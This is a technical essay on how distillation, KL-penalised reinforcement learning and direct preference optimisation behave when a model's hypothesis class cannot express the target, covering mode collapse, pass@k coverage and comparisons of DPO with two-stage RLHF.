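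Common implementations don't fully optimise the reverse KL, though. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a version that scores each token by its own divergence and ignores its effect on later tokens. In the example, the student would then match the teacher's choice of method, again trying algebra 70% of the time. Thinking Machines Lab reports that counting later tokens didn't improve performance.

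On-policy distillation has nevertheless done well. According to Qwen3 team figures reprinted by Thinking Machines Lab, a student distilled on fixed data scored 55.0% on the AIME'24 competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise a model from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts, and estimated by extrapolation that ordinary fine-tuning would need about two million prompts in total to reach 70%. However, the two methods in this replication also used different teachers. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the fixed data, while the on-policy teacher was Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the student. Full fine-tuning should allow a student to reproduce a teacher of its own size, so this gain is poor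 evidence about students that are too small for their teachers.

A teacher can also give poor guidance on text the student wrote. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gives low probabilities to the tokens that lead the student astray but does not penalize the wrong final answer, because it follows from the preceding text. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) found that once a student's text contains an error, training can bring the student closer to the teacher without making it more accurate, though the same pipeline did help a weaker student on an easier benchmark. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as the student's output gets longer.

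Researchers now disagree about whether the student has to write the training texts. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) separately varied the source of the texts, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Forward KL worked well regardless of the texts' source, while reverse KL worked better on texts the student wrote. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that texts sampled once from the student before training can work better than texts sampled throughout training, even though the student's output drifts away from them.

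### Is the class to blame?

Zhang and colleagues tested the role of the hypothesis class most directly. They first trained an expert by reinforcement learning from the student's own base model, which ensured that the student's class contained the expert. On number puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning matched this expert, and on-policy distillation was neither better nor faster. When the expert did not come from that base model, as with a much larger DeepSeek model on school mathematics, supervised fine-tuning fell well short.

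The first result shows that long outputs alone needn't cause problems. The second is harder to interpret because an outside expert is also further from the base model and writes in a different style. The student may therefore need more data or longer training, even if some setting of its parameters would match the expert. The comparison tested on-policy distillation only with the reachable expert, so it doesn't show how much the method would have helped with the outside one.

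Training on fixed data seems to hurt performance more when the hypothesis class is narrower. In Thinking Machines Lab's runs, a LoRA student trailed full fine-tuning of the same base model by 13% after training on a fixed set of the teacher's outputs, and by 6% after on-policy distillation. LoRA also performs poorly with large batches, so part of the difference may come from optimisation.

A loss that stops falling doesn't prove that the hypothesis class is too small. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), four students learned a new skill, with over 95% of answers exactly right and a reverse KL near zero. On tasks that depended on facts the students lacked, no model got above about 30%, and the reverse KL levelled off. An approximation gap would look the same. But the students might have learned those facts from ordinary demonstrations, which Thinking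 Machines Lab recommends using first to teach new knowledge, because reverse KL mostly reinforces what a model can already produce.

The tendency to make more mistakes after earlier ones also seems to come more from training than from size. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that larger models did better after long error-free histories but were no less affected by their own errors. For Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many errors the history contained. These models were trained differently and also use more computation per answer, so the experiment can't show which difference removed the effect.

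## What does reinforcement learning converge to in a limited class?

On-policy distillation moves a student towards the reverse-KL projection of a teacher. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the base model also targets a reverse-KL projection, but of the base model's distribution reweighted by the reward, rather than of a teacher. There may be no model that produces this reweighted distribution.

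### From a reward to a target

Write r(y) for the reward of an output y, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π || base),

where the average is over outputs from the policy π. In symbols, the target is

target(y) = base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · [log target(y) − log base(y) + log Z]. If we put this into J, the terms in log base(y) cancel, which leaves

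J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π || target).

Z depends on the base model and the reward but not on π, so one policy has a higher J than another exactly when its reverse KL from the target is lower. The best policy in any class is therefore the reverse-KL projection of the target onto that class, even if the class doesn't contain the target.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for the target as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. They point out that the resulting distribution may lie outside the class, and they distinguish choosing a bad target from approximating a good one badly. They also explain the problem with omitting the penalty, which is that if a single output has the highest reward, the best policy gives that output every time. Better exploration or a more accurate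 reward wouldn't change this, because any probability on the second-best output lowers the average reward.

### Pass-or-fail rewards and the filtered model

Much current training uses a verifier, a program that returns 1 if an output passes its check and 0 if it fails. It might run tests on code or check a proof. The validity of a policy is the probability that its output passes. Without a penalty, J equals the validity, so all policies that never fail have the same J, 1.

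Suppose the base model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.3, another correct answer B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer otherwise. A model that always answers A, a model that always answers B, and every mixture of the two get perfect scores from the verifier. One of these mixtures keeps the base model's proportions, 75% A and 25% B. This is the filtered model, the base model conditioned on passing the verifier. Drawing answers from the base model and discarding the wrong ones produces samples from it.

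The penalty favours the filtered model over the other perfect policies. For any policy π that never fails, Dymetman shows that

KL(π || base) = KL(π || filtered model) + log(1/V),

where V is the base model's validity. The last term is the same for all of them, so the filtered model is the closest to the base model.

When β is above zero, the target still contains some wrong answers. Its validity is V · e^(1/β) / (1 − V + V · e^(1/β)). In the example, that is 83% for β = 0.5, 99% for β = 0.2 and 99.99% for β = 0.1. A remains three times as likely as B at every β, because both have the same reward, so the target approaches the filtered model as β falls. The β needed for a given validity depends heavily on how often the base model is right. Dymetman calculates that to reach 90% validity, β should be 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

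This works in a class that contains the target. In a smaller class, a lower β can push the result away from the filtered model. For two policies π and π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = (validity of π′ − validity of π) − β · [KL(π′ || base) − KL(π || base)].

So one unit of KL lowers J as much as a loss of β in validity. Suppose a class contains only two policies, one that always answers A and one that gives A and B in the right proportions but is wrong 1% of the time. Their KLs from the base model are 1.204 and 0.856, so the second policy has the higher J when 0.348 · β > 0.01, or β above about 0.029. Below that, "always A" has the higher J, even though the target at such small β is almost identical to the filtered model.

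Dymetman argues that a similar choice arises with real language models. A model that writes one token at a time can easily memorise a single correct output, but to match the filtered model it has to get the probabilities right at every point where correct outputs diverge. For some base models and quite simple verifiers, no model of this kind can match it. Lowering β should therefore drive training towards a few memorised outputs. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, because nobody has proved that the most valid policies in a real model's class are also the narrowest.

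### An experiment with 27 sequences

Dymetman tested the prediction in the earlier toy model, where an output of three tokens is valid if the first and last match. Each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible outputs, nine of them valid. This is few enough that everything could be computed exactly. The base model has random, mildly uneven probabilities and a validity of about 0.35. Training can reach only bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Dymetman maximised J by gradient ascent, with 8,000 steps for each β.

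| β | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

As β fell, validity rose to nearly 1, but entropy collapsed. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0, the same as a uniform distribution over about seven sequences. The entropy of the policy trained with β = 0.01 is close to 0, which is the entropy of a model that always produces the same sequence.

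Dymetman also measured the total variation distance from the filtered model, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same output. At low β, the distance settled near 0.67, although a direct search of the same class found a policy at about 0.37. Across eight random base models, the distance at β = 0.02 averaged 0.70 and validity averaged 0.996.

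The forward-KL projection of the filtered model keeps more of the variety, but its validity is only about 0.39, hardly better than the base model's. If the verifier is available when the model is in use, developers could instead sample from the base model and discard the failures. The outputs then follow exactly the filtered model's distribution, and each valid one takes about three attempts on average.

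The class itself causes part of the collapse. The third token depends only on the second, so if two different first tokens could lead to the same middle token, the model would sometimes repeat the wrong one. A policy that never fails must pair each middle token with a single first token, so it can produce at most three of the nine valid sequences, and its entropy is at most log 3, or 1.10. This limit applies to any training method that reaches a validity of 1 in this class.

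But the class doesn't explain the fall from three sequences to one. It contains policies arbitrarily close to one that produces only 000, 111 and 222, in the base model's proportions. That policy never fails, and it is closer to the base model than "always 000" is, so its J is higher at every β. Its distance from the filtered model would be about 0.49. So the policy that training reached is not the reverse-KL projection, and the difference is an optimisation gap. By a rough estimate, the two values of J differ by only 0.004 at β = 0.01, so gradient ascent has very little signal to follow.

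Dymetman found that training also collapsed at low β in a class with no restriction on the third token, even though this class contains the filtered model. Starting from the solution for a higher β made the collapse much milder, so the outcome depends on the path of training.

The toy also differs from ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from a policy inside its class. The toy's base model is outside the bigram class because its third token depends on both earlier tokens. The class therefore excludes the target even when there is no reward and the target is the base model.

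### Why training favours answers that are already common

A policy can collapse onto one correct answer even in an unrestricted class, where neither the reward nor the class favours one correct answer over another. In the three-answer example, suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit, so that every policy is available, and the model is trained on the reward alone by gradient ascent in very small steps. At each step, a correct answer's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. A starts out three times as likely as B, so its logit rises three times as fast, which increases the ratio between their probabilities. When validity reaches 99%, A has a probability of 95% and B only 4%. A policy with the same validity and the base model's proportions would give them 74% and 25%.

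*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of pressure to the expected-reward objective itself and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which removes the advantage of common answers. Without a KL penalty, this makes probabilities proportional to reward, so A and B would end up equally likely. The result keeps more variety than the filtered model but discards the base model's information that A is the more natural answer.

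With pass-or-fail rewards, the objective gives all perfect policies the same score, so I think the pressure towards A comes from how gradient ascent maximises the objective rather than from the objective itself.

### When the target itself loses diversity

When rewards take more than two values, the target multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards. A low β therefore turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

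Reward models trained on human comparisons usually set d to the log-odds that people prefer the first output. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to another, and the base model gives both equally often. Then d = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The target gives the more popular answer 60% of the time when β = 1, but 98% of the time when β = 0.1. Researchers call this preference collapse. A larger class wouldn't help, because the minority's answer has almost disappeared from the target. A class too small to match the target might preserve more of the minority's answer.

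Preference collapse is a good explanation when a chat model trained on human ratings starts to give everyone the same answer. It can't explain why a model trained with a verifier loses some of its correct answers, because the target for a pass-or-fail reward keeps all correct answers in their original proportions. That target does lose the variety among wrong answers, which is the purpose of the training.

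### Coverage and pass@k

Nobody can list all the correct outputs for a real language model, so researchers usually measure its results over repeated attempts. One such measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems.

A model that always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest has the same pass@1, 60%, as a model that solves every problem 60% of the time. With ten attempts, the first model's pass@10 is still 60%, while the second's is 1 − 0.4^10, or 99.99%. A user with a verifier would much prefer the second model, since the verifier can pick out the correct attempt.

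To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

Pass@k measures coverage of problems, not variety among correct answers. Dymetman's collapsed policy has a pass@k close to 100% for every k, because its one remaining output is valid. Pass@k falls only if training reduces the chance of success on some problems, usually hard ones that the base model solved only occasionally. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. If training cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls to 23%.

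Yue and colleagues (2025) are usually cited for such losses. As Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) summarise in *The Choice of Divergence*, reinforcement learning with a verifier consistently raises pass@1, but pass@k often stagnates or drops below the base model's. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, cite the same work for a stronger claim, that trained models produce only solutions that were already likely under the base model. They tested this themselves on only one problem, with 16 answers from each model, which is very little evidence.

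Coverage doesn't always fall. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics without a KL penalty, average pass@k over seven test sets fell from 55.1% to 51.8%. The same algorithm raised it from 65.4% to 67.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen's score fell by nearly seven points on each of two sets of competition problems, but each set has only 30 problems, so the drop is two problems per set.

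A fall in pass@k also doesn't show that a solution has left the hypothesis class. A solution with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear in only about 2.5% of runs of 256 attempts, so it would usually count as lost.

### Training towards the filtered model directly

If the reverse KL causes the loss of diversity, another divergence might avoid it. Kruszewski and colleagues make the filtered model the explicit target and use a family of divergences with an adjustable parameter α between 0 and 1:

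D_α = [1 − Σ π(y)^α · filtered(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)].

D_α approaches the forward KL as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL as α approaches 1. The reverse KL from the filtered model is infinite for any policy that sometimes fails, but D_α is finite for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

The formula splits into a penalty for wrong answers and a penalty for wrong proportions among the correct ones. For a policy that fails 10% of the time, the first penalty is 0.105 in the limit α → 0, about 0.2 at α = 0.5, and about 100 at α = 0.999. The second stays finite, so near α = 1 the total depends almost entirely on how often the policy answers correctly.

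During training, a correct answer receives the score

(filtered(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

capped at 10, and a wrong answer receives −1. Suppose a correct answer has fallen to a quarter of its probability under the filtered model, while another has risen to one and a half times its own. At α = 0.25 their scores are 1.83 and −0.26, so training brings the neglected answer back. At α = 0.999 both scores are almost exactly 0, and the method reduces to ordinary pass-or-fail training. There is also a simpler route to the forward KL. Developers can sample answers from the base model, keep the correct ones and imitate them.

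Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They trained the model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. They mainly compared the method with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer against the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt.

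| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Higher values of α generally improved single attempts but lowered coverage. GRPO without a penalty gained almost 15 points on pass@1 but lost 5.5 points, or 11 problems, on pass@256. It made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but some hard ones became unsolvable within 256 attempts. Small differences in the last column mean little, because one problem is half a point. Nine problems were lost between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97, and four were regained at α = 0.98, which looks like noise.

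Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that models lose diversity because of the choice of divergence within a restricted class. The steady trend with α supports the role of the divergence, but the evidence for the role of the class is much weaker. GRPO without a penalty has no unique target, so its loss of coverage could come entirely from gradient ascent favouring common answers. With a penalty of β = 0.1, coverage didn't fall at all.

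The run with the penalty also ended far from its target. If the penalty worked as in the formula, the target would have a 99.6% success rate on a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, but the run's average pass@1 was 60.7%. The shortfall may not come from the class, since the test problems weren't in the training data and training lasted just 200 steps. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the divergences lead to different optima in the class or only to different paths through it.

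### Changing the penalty instead

Li and colleagues kept the reward but changed the penalty that keeps the model close to the base model. This changes the target as well as the projection, since the formula with exp(r(y)/β) applies only to a reverse-KL penalty. Their method also uses only the penalty on prompts that Llama solved in at least six of eight attempts, and only the reward on the rest. With forward KL, minimizing the penalty amounts to imitating correct answers that the base model wrote before training.

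Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries and tested on Bird (which resembles the training data), Spider (a different set of database questions), and six sets of mathematics problems. The single-attempt scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token.

| Penalty | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
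|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL did equally well, and both lost coverage compared with the base model. If reverse KL made the model lose correct answers that forward KL preserves, the difference should appear on Bird, because the model trained on that kind of prompt. Instead, it appears on Spider and mathematics. On Spider, the reverse-KL model had the same pass@16 as the model with no penalty, and on mathematics it did worse. This looks more like forgetting skills that training didn't exercise than projection onto too small a class. Regular practice on the base model's own correct answers might prevent such forgetting with either direction of KL.

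## What happens when preferences are fitted directly to the policy?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, but people usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, called two-stage training, developers first use people's comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers. This is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. They then train the policy to increase that score, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

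Both methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

A reward difference of 1 means the better answer wins 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means it wins 88% of the time. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. The reward model's loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), summed over the comparisons.

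### The implicit reward

Recall that, with the KL penalty, the reward and its target satisfy

r(y) = β · log(target(y)/base(y)) + β · log Z.

Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. DPO puts the policy in the target's place and trains it with the reward model's loss:

−Σ log σ( β · log(π(preferred)/base(preferred)) − β · log(π(rejected)/base(rejected)) ).

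The policy's implicit reward is β · log(π(y)/base(y)). Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often, and 73% of people prefer the first. Their implicit rewards should then differ by 1. With β = 0.5, the log of the ratio between the two probabilities has to be 2, so the policy gives the first answer 88% of the time. Two-stage training would give the same figure.

The equivalence depends on the formula for the target, the best of all possible policies. If the class lacks the target, two-stage training with a correct reward model converges to the target's reverse-KL projection onto the class, and that policy's implicit reward generally differs from the true reward. (The "true" reward is the one behind the comparisons, which may still be a wrong objective.) DPO instead looks for the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding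 the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, point out that every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The policy DPO finds is therefore optimal for its implicit reward, but that reward may fit people's preferences poorly.

### A projection weighted by the comparisons

Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO chooses the implicit reward r in the class that minimises

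Σ n(i, j) · KL( true win rates for i and j || win rates for i and j under r ),

where n(i, j) is the number of times the dataset compares answers i and j. They call this a reverse KL, but the true distribution comes first, so in the terms used here it is a forward KL. If the class can express the true reward, every term is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts determine the compromise, as the mix of prompts does in imitation.

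Their example has one prompt and three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The base model gives each answer a third of the time. Fine-tuning can change only one number, t, and the policy is proportional to [e^t, e^−t, 1]. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are therefore βt, −βt and 0, which puts answer 3 exactly halfway between the other two. In fact answer 1 is the one in the middle, so no value of t fits all three pairs:

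| Pair | How often the better answer wins | t that fits this pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | answer 2 wins 73% | −0.5/β |
| 2 and 3 | answer 2 wins 88% | −2/β |
| 1 and 3 | answer 1 wins 73% | 1/β |

If nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, DPO ends up close to t = 1/β, which is 0.5 for β = 2. The table below shows the result, with all rewards shifted down by 1 as in the paper.

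| Policy, β = 2 | t | Answer 1 | Answer 2 (best) | Answer 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 0.88 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.21 | 27% | 41% | 33% | 1.08 |
| Two-stage training | −0.33 | 23% | 45% | 32% | 1.13 |

With the lopsided data, DPO makes the second-best answer the most likely, and the policy becomes worse than the model it started from. Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a better optimiser would help.

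Two-stage training can't lower expected reward below the base model's if the reward model is right. The base model belongs to the class and incurs no penalty, so the best policy in the class must have an expected reward at least as high. A reward model with a separate number for each answer can recover the true rewards from any mix of comparisons that links all three answers. For large β, Gopalan and colleagues derive t = −1/(2β) for the resulting policy, which has the right sign. At β = 2 this gives −0.25, while the exact value is −0.33.

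If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons between answers 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the data. Pairs drawn at random from this base model would all be equally common, so DPO would do fairly well. But developers often reuse comparisons of answers from other models, and these may not be balanced.

The example also gives the reward model more freedom than the policy. If the reward model also had to put answer 3 halfway, it would learn the same wrong rewards from the same comparisons, and two-stage training would end at the same t as DPO.

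### Giving the fit more freedom than the policy

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which keeps the single stage but gives the fit some of the freedom that a separate reward model would have. Each answer in the training data gets an adjustable offset δ, which training adds to its implicit reward. If the offsets could take any values, they could explain all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore only allows offsets that would not change which way two-stage training moves the policy. For small changes to the policy, this means that

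Σ base(y) · δ(y) · ∇log base(y) = 0,

where ∇log base(y) is the gradient that says how each parameter affects the log-probability of y.

In the example, the condition requires answers 1 and 2 to have the same offset, because raising both rewards equally gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The shifted rewards then split neatly:

[1, 2, 0] = [−0.5, 0.5, 0] + [1.5, 1.5, 0].

The first part is an implicit reward with βt = −0.5, and the second is a permitted offset. Every pair now fits perfectly, so t = −1/(2β) regardless of the counts.

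In a run with 50 comparisons between answers 1 and 3 and five for each of the other pairs, DPO reached t = 0.40 and an expected reward of 0.895, while AuxDPO reached t = −0.50 and 1.199. These figures are for β = 1, which is too small for the approximation to be accurate. At this β, the exact two-stage solution is close to t = −1.0, with an expected reward of about 1.42, so AuxDPO achieved slightly less than half of the possible improvement.

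Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B, using MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They trained the model on either UltraFeedback, a large collection of general preference data, or part of MMLU-Pro, with right answers preferred to wrong ones. IPO and DPOP are earlier variants of DPO.

| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
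|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects. In history it fell from 38% to 33%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47%.

These are large gains, but it isn't clear that they come from correcting a misspecified class. None of the language-model tests includes two-stage training, which AuxDPO is supposed to reproduce. A model with eight billion adjustable parameters also has far more parameters than there are answers in the training data. If the gradients of those answers are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the condition, and AuxDPO is the same as DPO. In that case, small changes to the policy could produce any pattern of implicit rewards on the training answers, so the class wouldn't be too small for them.

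The implementation for large models avoids zero offsets by enforcing the condition only loosely, one batch at a time, and by favouring larger offsets. The offsets may therefore be absorbing noisy or unusual comparisons, which could help a model whatever its class. When Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last block of the network, or a small LoRA adapter inside it, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO, as their theory predicts. The theory gives much less reason to expect a gain of 12 points over DPO when every parameter can change.

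### Which of the two classes is too small?

Two-stage training uses two hypothesis classes, one for the reward model and one for the policy, and either can be too small. Shi and colleagues compare the methods in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They measure success by J, the expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model's class contains the true reward | Reward model's class lacks it |
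|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the target | Both methods reach the target | DPO reaches the target, two-stage training may not |
| Policy class lacks the target | Two-stage training finds the best policy in the class, DPO may not | Either can be better |

Their example of a policy class that is too small uses essentially the one-number class above, but with answers 1 and 2 equally good and answer 3 worse. Comparisons between 1 and 3 push t up, and those between 2 and 3 push it down equally hard. Balanced data therefore doesn't always protect DPO. If all pairs are equally common, DPO stays at t = 0 and gives answer 3 a third of the time, however bad that answer is.

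Two-stage training can avoid the bad answer by settling on one of the good ones. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.1, it gives the bad answer less than 0.01% of the time. But it almost always gives the same one of the two good answers, which may not satisfy a user who values variety.

The outcome reverses if the restriction applies to the reward model instead. A reward model that has to set answer 3's reward halfway between the other two gives all three the same reward. Two-stage training then has no reward differences to optimise and returns the base model, while DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches the target.

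When the reward and policy classes are both too small but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO give the same policy. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's answers, can sometimes beat both. But Shi and colleagues prove that, even with a good reward model, online DPO can't always make up for a policy class that is too small.

Reward models have often been smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues mention a 2022 system with a reward model of six billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion. Judging an answer may take less capacity than writing one, so the reward model's class was not necessarily too small.

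Some preferences don't fit any reward function, however large the reward model. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If the pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward. Swamy and colleagues note that such cycles can arise when a dataset combines raters with different views. DPO has the same problem because it also uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

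Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, using prompts from a safety dataset. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. They weakened the policy class by freezing the first half of the network's blocks, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

Two-stage training beat online DPO when it had the true reward and the policy was weakened. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weakened, whether the policy was full or weakened. This matches the theory, but in the tests with a strong reward model, two-stage training used the true reward instead of one learned from comparisons. Freezing layers can also make training harder, so the results don't prove that the frozen policy class lacked a better solution.

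### Why a policy may need more comparisons than a reward model

DPO can also do worse when the reward and policy classes are both large enough, if comparisons are scarce. A reward model only has to score finished answers, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest of the answer is written, so its probabilities must reflect how well the base model tends to continue from there.

Suppose an answer has two words and the reward is 1 if the second word is right, whatever the first word is, and 0 otherwise. The base model gets the second word right 90% of the time after "yes" but only 10% of the time after "no". With β = 1, the target multiplies the base model's probability of each first word by the average of exp(reward) over its continuations, which is 0.9 · e + 0.1 = 2.55 for "yes" and 0.1 · e + 0.9 = 1.17 for "no". The policy must therefore raise the odds of "yes" over "no" by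 a factor of about 2.2, although the reward doesn't depend on the first word. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes the policy's task more complex than the reward model's, because the policy depends on the base model's probabilities as well as the reward.

They prove a version of this for answers of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, with k much smaller than d, and the learner already knows how to score the second token. With n comparisons, the squared error in the estimated reward differences is:

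| Method | Error, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Reward model restricted to k features | at most k · log d / n |
| Reward model with a penalty that favours few features | at most √(k · log d / n) |
| DPO by maximum likelihood | at most d/n |
| DPO by any estimator, for n of order d² or more | at least d/n |

If 10 of 10,000 features matter, k · log d is about 92, so the restricted reward model needs roughly a hundredth of the comparisons. Rewards that depend on few features are plausible, since Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which an effective reward model used only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features.

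But fitting the restricted reward model generally requires a search through combinations of features, which quickly becomes impractical. The penalty is easy to compute, but its guarantee is much weaker. The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d², and √(k · log d / n) is then larger than d/n. So the theorem doesn't show that the reward model fitted with the penalty beats DPO in that range, though that model may well do better than its guarantee. The theorem also doesn't directly extend to answers of three or more tokens.

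Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, either as a reward model or with DPO. With fewer comparisons, the separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. This result is more relevant than the theorem to anyone choosing between the methods, but it comes from a single small model.

### Does a simple verifier narrow the search?

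Swamy and colleagues ask why two-stage training usually does better in practice than direct fitting. This is puzzling because they prove that, under idealised assumptions, both methods have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. A reward model also can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on.

Their explanation is that a good reward model (a verifier) is often simpler than a good policy (a generator). Neural networks seem to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the hypothesis class also contains very complicated ones. Two-stage training would therefore first find a simple reward and then consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search the whole policy class.

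To test this, they trained models from the open Pythia family to summarise posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They used the DPO loss for both methods to rule out the optimiser as an explanation for any difference. The offline method trained on human comparisons. For the online method, they trained a reward model on those same comparisons and had the policy write 25 summaries per post. The reward model ranked the summaries, and the highest- and lowest-ranked formed a new comparison. The online method won more often with the same number of training steps. It also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human data.

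Further experiments were meant to rule out other explanations:

- Nearly tripling the number of prompts with extra ones for the online method to practise on hardly helped, so the benefit probably doesn't come from having more training examples.
- When all the original comparisons came from a single model, online training that started from that model only roughly matched offline DPO. But it still improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, so that gain doesn't depend on a varied dataset.
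- Ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than implicit rewards, even with the same starting model and training data.
- A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging these summaries really is simple.

Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. With ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference summary, online training brought no improvement, although further offline training raised the score slightly.

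The ROUGE-L result is weak evidence. The reward model isn't given the reference summary for a new post, so it can't learn to predict the overlap very well, and the online method should fail with a poor reward model under any explanation of its success. The two-word result is more informative, but it also fits Shi and colleagues' account, because with only two words to generate, the policy has much less to infer about how an answer will continue.

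### Where the explanations conflict

Gopalan et al. and Shi et al. describe gaps that remain even with unlimited comparisons, because the policy class doesn't contain the target. Swamy et al. predict that the gap they study would disappear with enough data, which would determine the right policy everywhere. When they varied the dataset size, the online method's lead stayed roughly constant at 10 to 12 percentage points, as one would expect if the policy class were too small. Swamy et al. reply that even the full dataset may be far too small for the gap to start closing, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

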